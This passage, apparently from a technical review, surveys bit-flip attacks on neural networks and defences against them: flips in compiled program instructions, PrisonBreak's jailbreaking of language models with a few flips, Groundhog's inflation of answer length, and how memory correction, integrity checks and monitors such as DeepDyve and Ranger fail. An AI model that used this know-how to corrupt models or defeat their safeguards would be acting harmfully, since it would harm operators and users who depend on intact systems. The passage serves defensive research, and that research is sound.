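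Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another solution. Integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The integer-only networks described above already add this way, but they also use 32-bit biases and round between layers.

### Flips in the program

A compiler can turn a network into a standalone program that stores its instructions separately from the weights. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues compiled 13 image classifiers and flipped every bit of their instructions, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the flips reduced accuracy to random guessing. Every program had more than 11,000 such flips, and about four fifths of them made the program assign most inputs to the same class. Such a flip leaves the weights intact and the certificate true of them, but the program no longer computes the certified function.

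Chen and colleagues' counts suggest that quantisation helps somewhat, although they conclude that it makes no notable difference. They compiled three of the networks in both floating-point and quantised form. With quantisation, the share of vulnerable bits fell from 3.52% to 2.17% in the first network, from 2.97% to 0.84% in the second and from 2.79% to 0.52% in the third. But the quantised programs were longer, so the first network had more vulnerable bits in total when quantised than in floating-point form.

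BFAVerifier can't simply add instruction bits to its list, because a flipped instruction may end a calculation early or return a block of zeros, which isn't necessarily equivalent to changing the network's weights. A checksum is a more natural defence, since the instructions should never change while the program runs. But the routine that compares checksums is also code, and Chen and colleagues show that a single flip can make the program skip it. Their defence builds the checksum into the network's calculations. It stopped 97.51% of attacks on average and slowed the programs by 2.47%, but it was tested against three kinds of attacker, and the results don't prove that it would stop others.

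### Language models

The largest network with full BFAVerifier results has 129,900 parameters, while the smallest language model that CoarseHammer broke has 1.5 billion, over 11,000 times as many. Other attacks on language models also use few flips. Abumandour and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak* (2024), which, according to its title, jailbreaks large language models with at most 25 flips. Jailbreaking a model means making it answer requests that it should refuse.

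A corrupted language model can also fail by giving answers that are far too long, even if they are correct. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, study models that send each token (a word or part of a word) through a few specialised subnetworks called experts. They flip bits so that the model stops choosing the experts that help it end an answer. Six flips roughly tripled the length of answers from one such model, Mixtral, when it classified a set of news articles, while its accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.0%. On a DeepSeek model, 18 flips made the answers hundreds of times as long, but accuracy fell from 81% to 38%. Lin and colleagues simulated the flips rather than carrying out the attack on hardware.

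Customers often pay by the token, so longer answers cost more even when they are right. A certificate for the predicted class would not cover the Mixtral result. To cover it, a verifier would have to prove that the model ends its answer within some number of tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the bounds would get looser with every step.

It is also unclear how to define an input region for text, because there are no intermediate values between two words as there are between two pixel values. One option is a finite list of rewordings. If ten words in a prompt can each be kept or replaced by one of five synonyms, the region contains 6^10, or about 60 million, prompts. Testing each prompt with every possible single-bit flip in a model of 3.2 billion 8-bit parameters would take about 1.5 × 10^18 runs.

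The other option is a box around the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. A box is easier for a verifier to handle, but most points in it correspond to no text, and a sentence with the same meaning may lie outside it. The embeddings are also stored parameters, so a bit flip can change a word's embedding everywhere the word occurs. Language models also multiply varying values together, even when the weights are intact, and the published SymPoly rules don't cover such products.

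### Protecting the memory

Error-correcting memory usually adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single flip among those 72 bits and detect any two. As long as the correction works, a lone flip never reaches the network, and a certificate for m = 1 and n = 1 adds no protection. But Abumandour and colleagues cite work that produced Rowhammer flips in such memory. Three flips can trigger the correction meant for a single flip, and the memory controller then wrongly changes a fourth bit. A 64-bit word holds eight 8-bit weights, so the flips may fall in different weights, which BFAVerifier's default limit doesn't cover.

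Error correction makes the remaining cases easier to list, because the three flips must fall in the same word. The 129,900-parameter network fills about 16,240 words, and each has 59,640 possible sets of three flips, for a total of about 970 million. At the 13 milliseconds per check estimated earlier for the naive method, one graphics processor would take about 146 days to check one region, and a hundred would take a day and a half. None of the certificates described so far uses this restriction. Words with four or more flips would still need separate treatment, and the system must stop or reload its weights whenever it detects a double flip.

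Separating the memory of different programs prevents one program from disturbing another's data. According to Abumandour and colleagues, a system called Citadel does this using 7.2% more memory on average, and it would stop CoarseHammer. It would not stop an attacker who uses voltage changes or laser pulses.

Integrity checks compare the parameters with a stored signature. If a reliable check covered every parameter immediately before each run, an ordinary certificate for intact weights would be enough. Real checks leave gaps in time and coverage. Abumandour and colleagues note that most published defences protect only the weights. One defence adds error correction to the weights but leaves the 32-bit biases exposed, and another guards only the highest bits of the 8-bit weights.

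Monitoring the network's behaviour also has limits. Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve, which runs a smaller checking network and repeats the calculation when the two disagree. After 20 bit flips in each network, it raised an alarm on more than 96% of inputs, but repeating the calculation with the same corrupted parameters could not restore the right answer. They also tested Ranger, which clips each layer's output to the range seen in training. Ranger left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged on all six image and speech networks, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips to nearly the same range.

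Selective protection works better with a certificate. The parameters that CoarseHammer targets make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits in the language models, so keeping two extra copies of them and taking a majority vote would add less than 0.08% to a model's parameter memory. If the hardware reliably rules out flips in the high-precision biases, BFAVerifier can leave those biases out and certify the 8-bit weights alone. An attacker who chooses bits carefully could still corrupt several of those weights at once. In the simulations by Abumandour and colleagues, the 2019 gradient search needed only 6 to 19 flips to bring four of the networks to chance accuracy. The protected copies also need safe storage. Rowhammer doesn't reach memory on the processor chip, but lasers can flip bits there.
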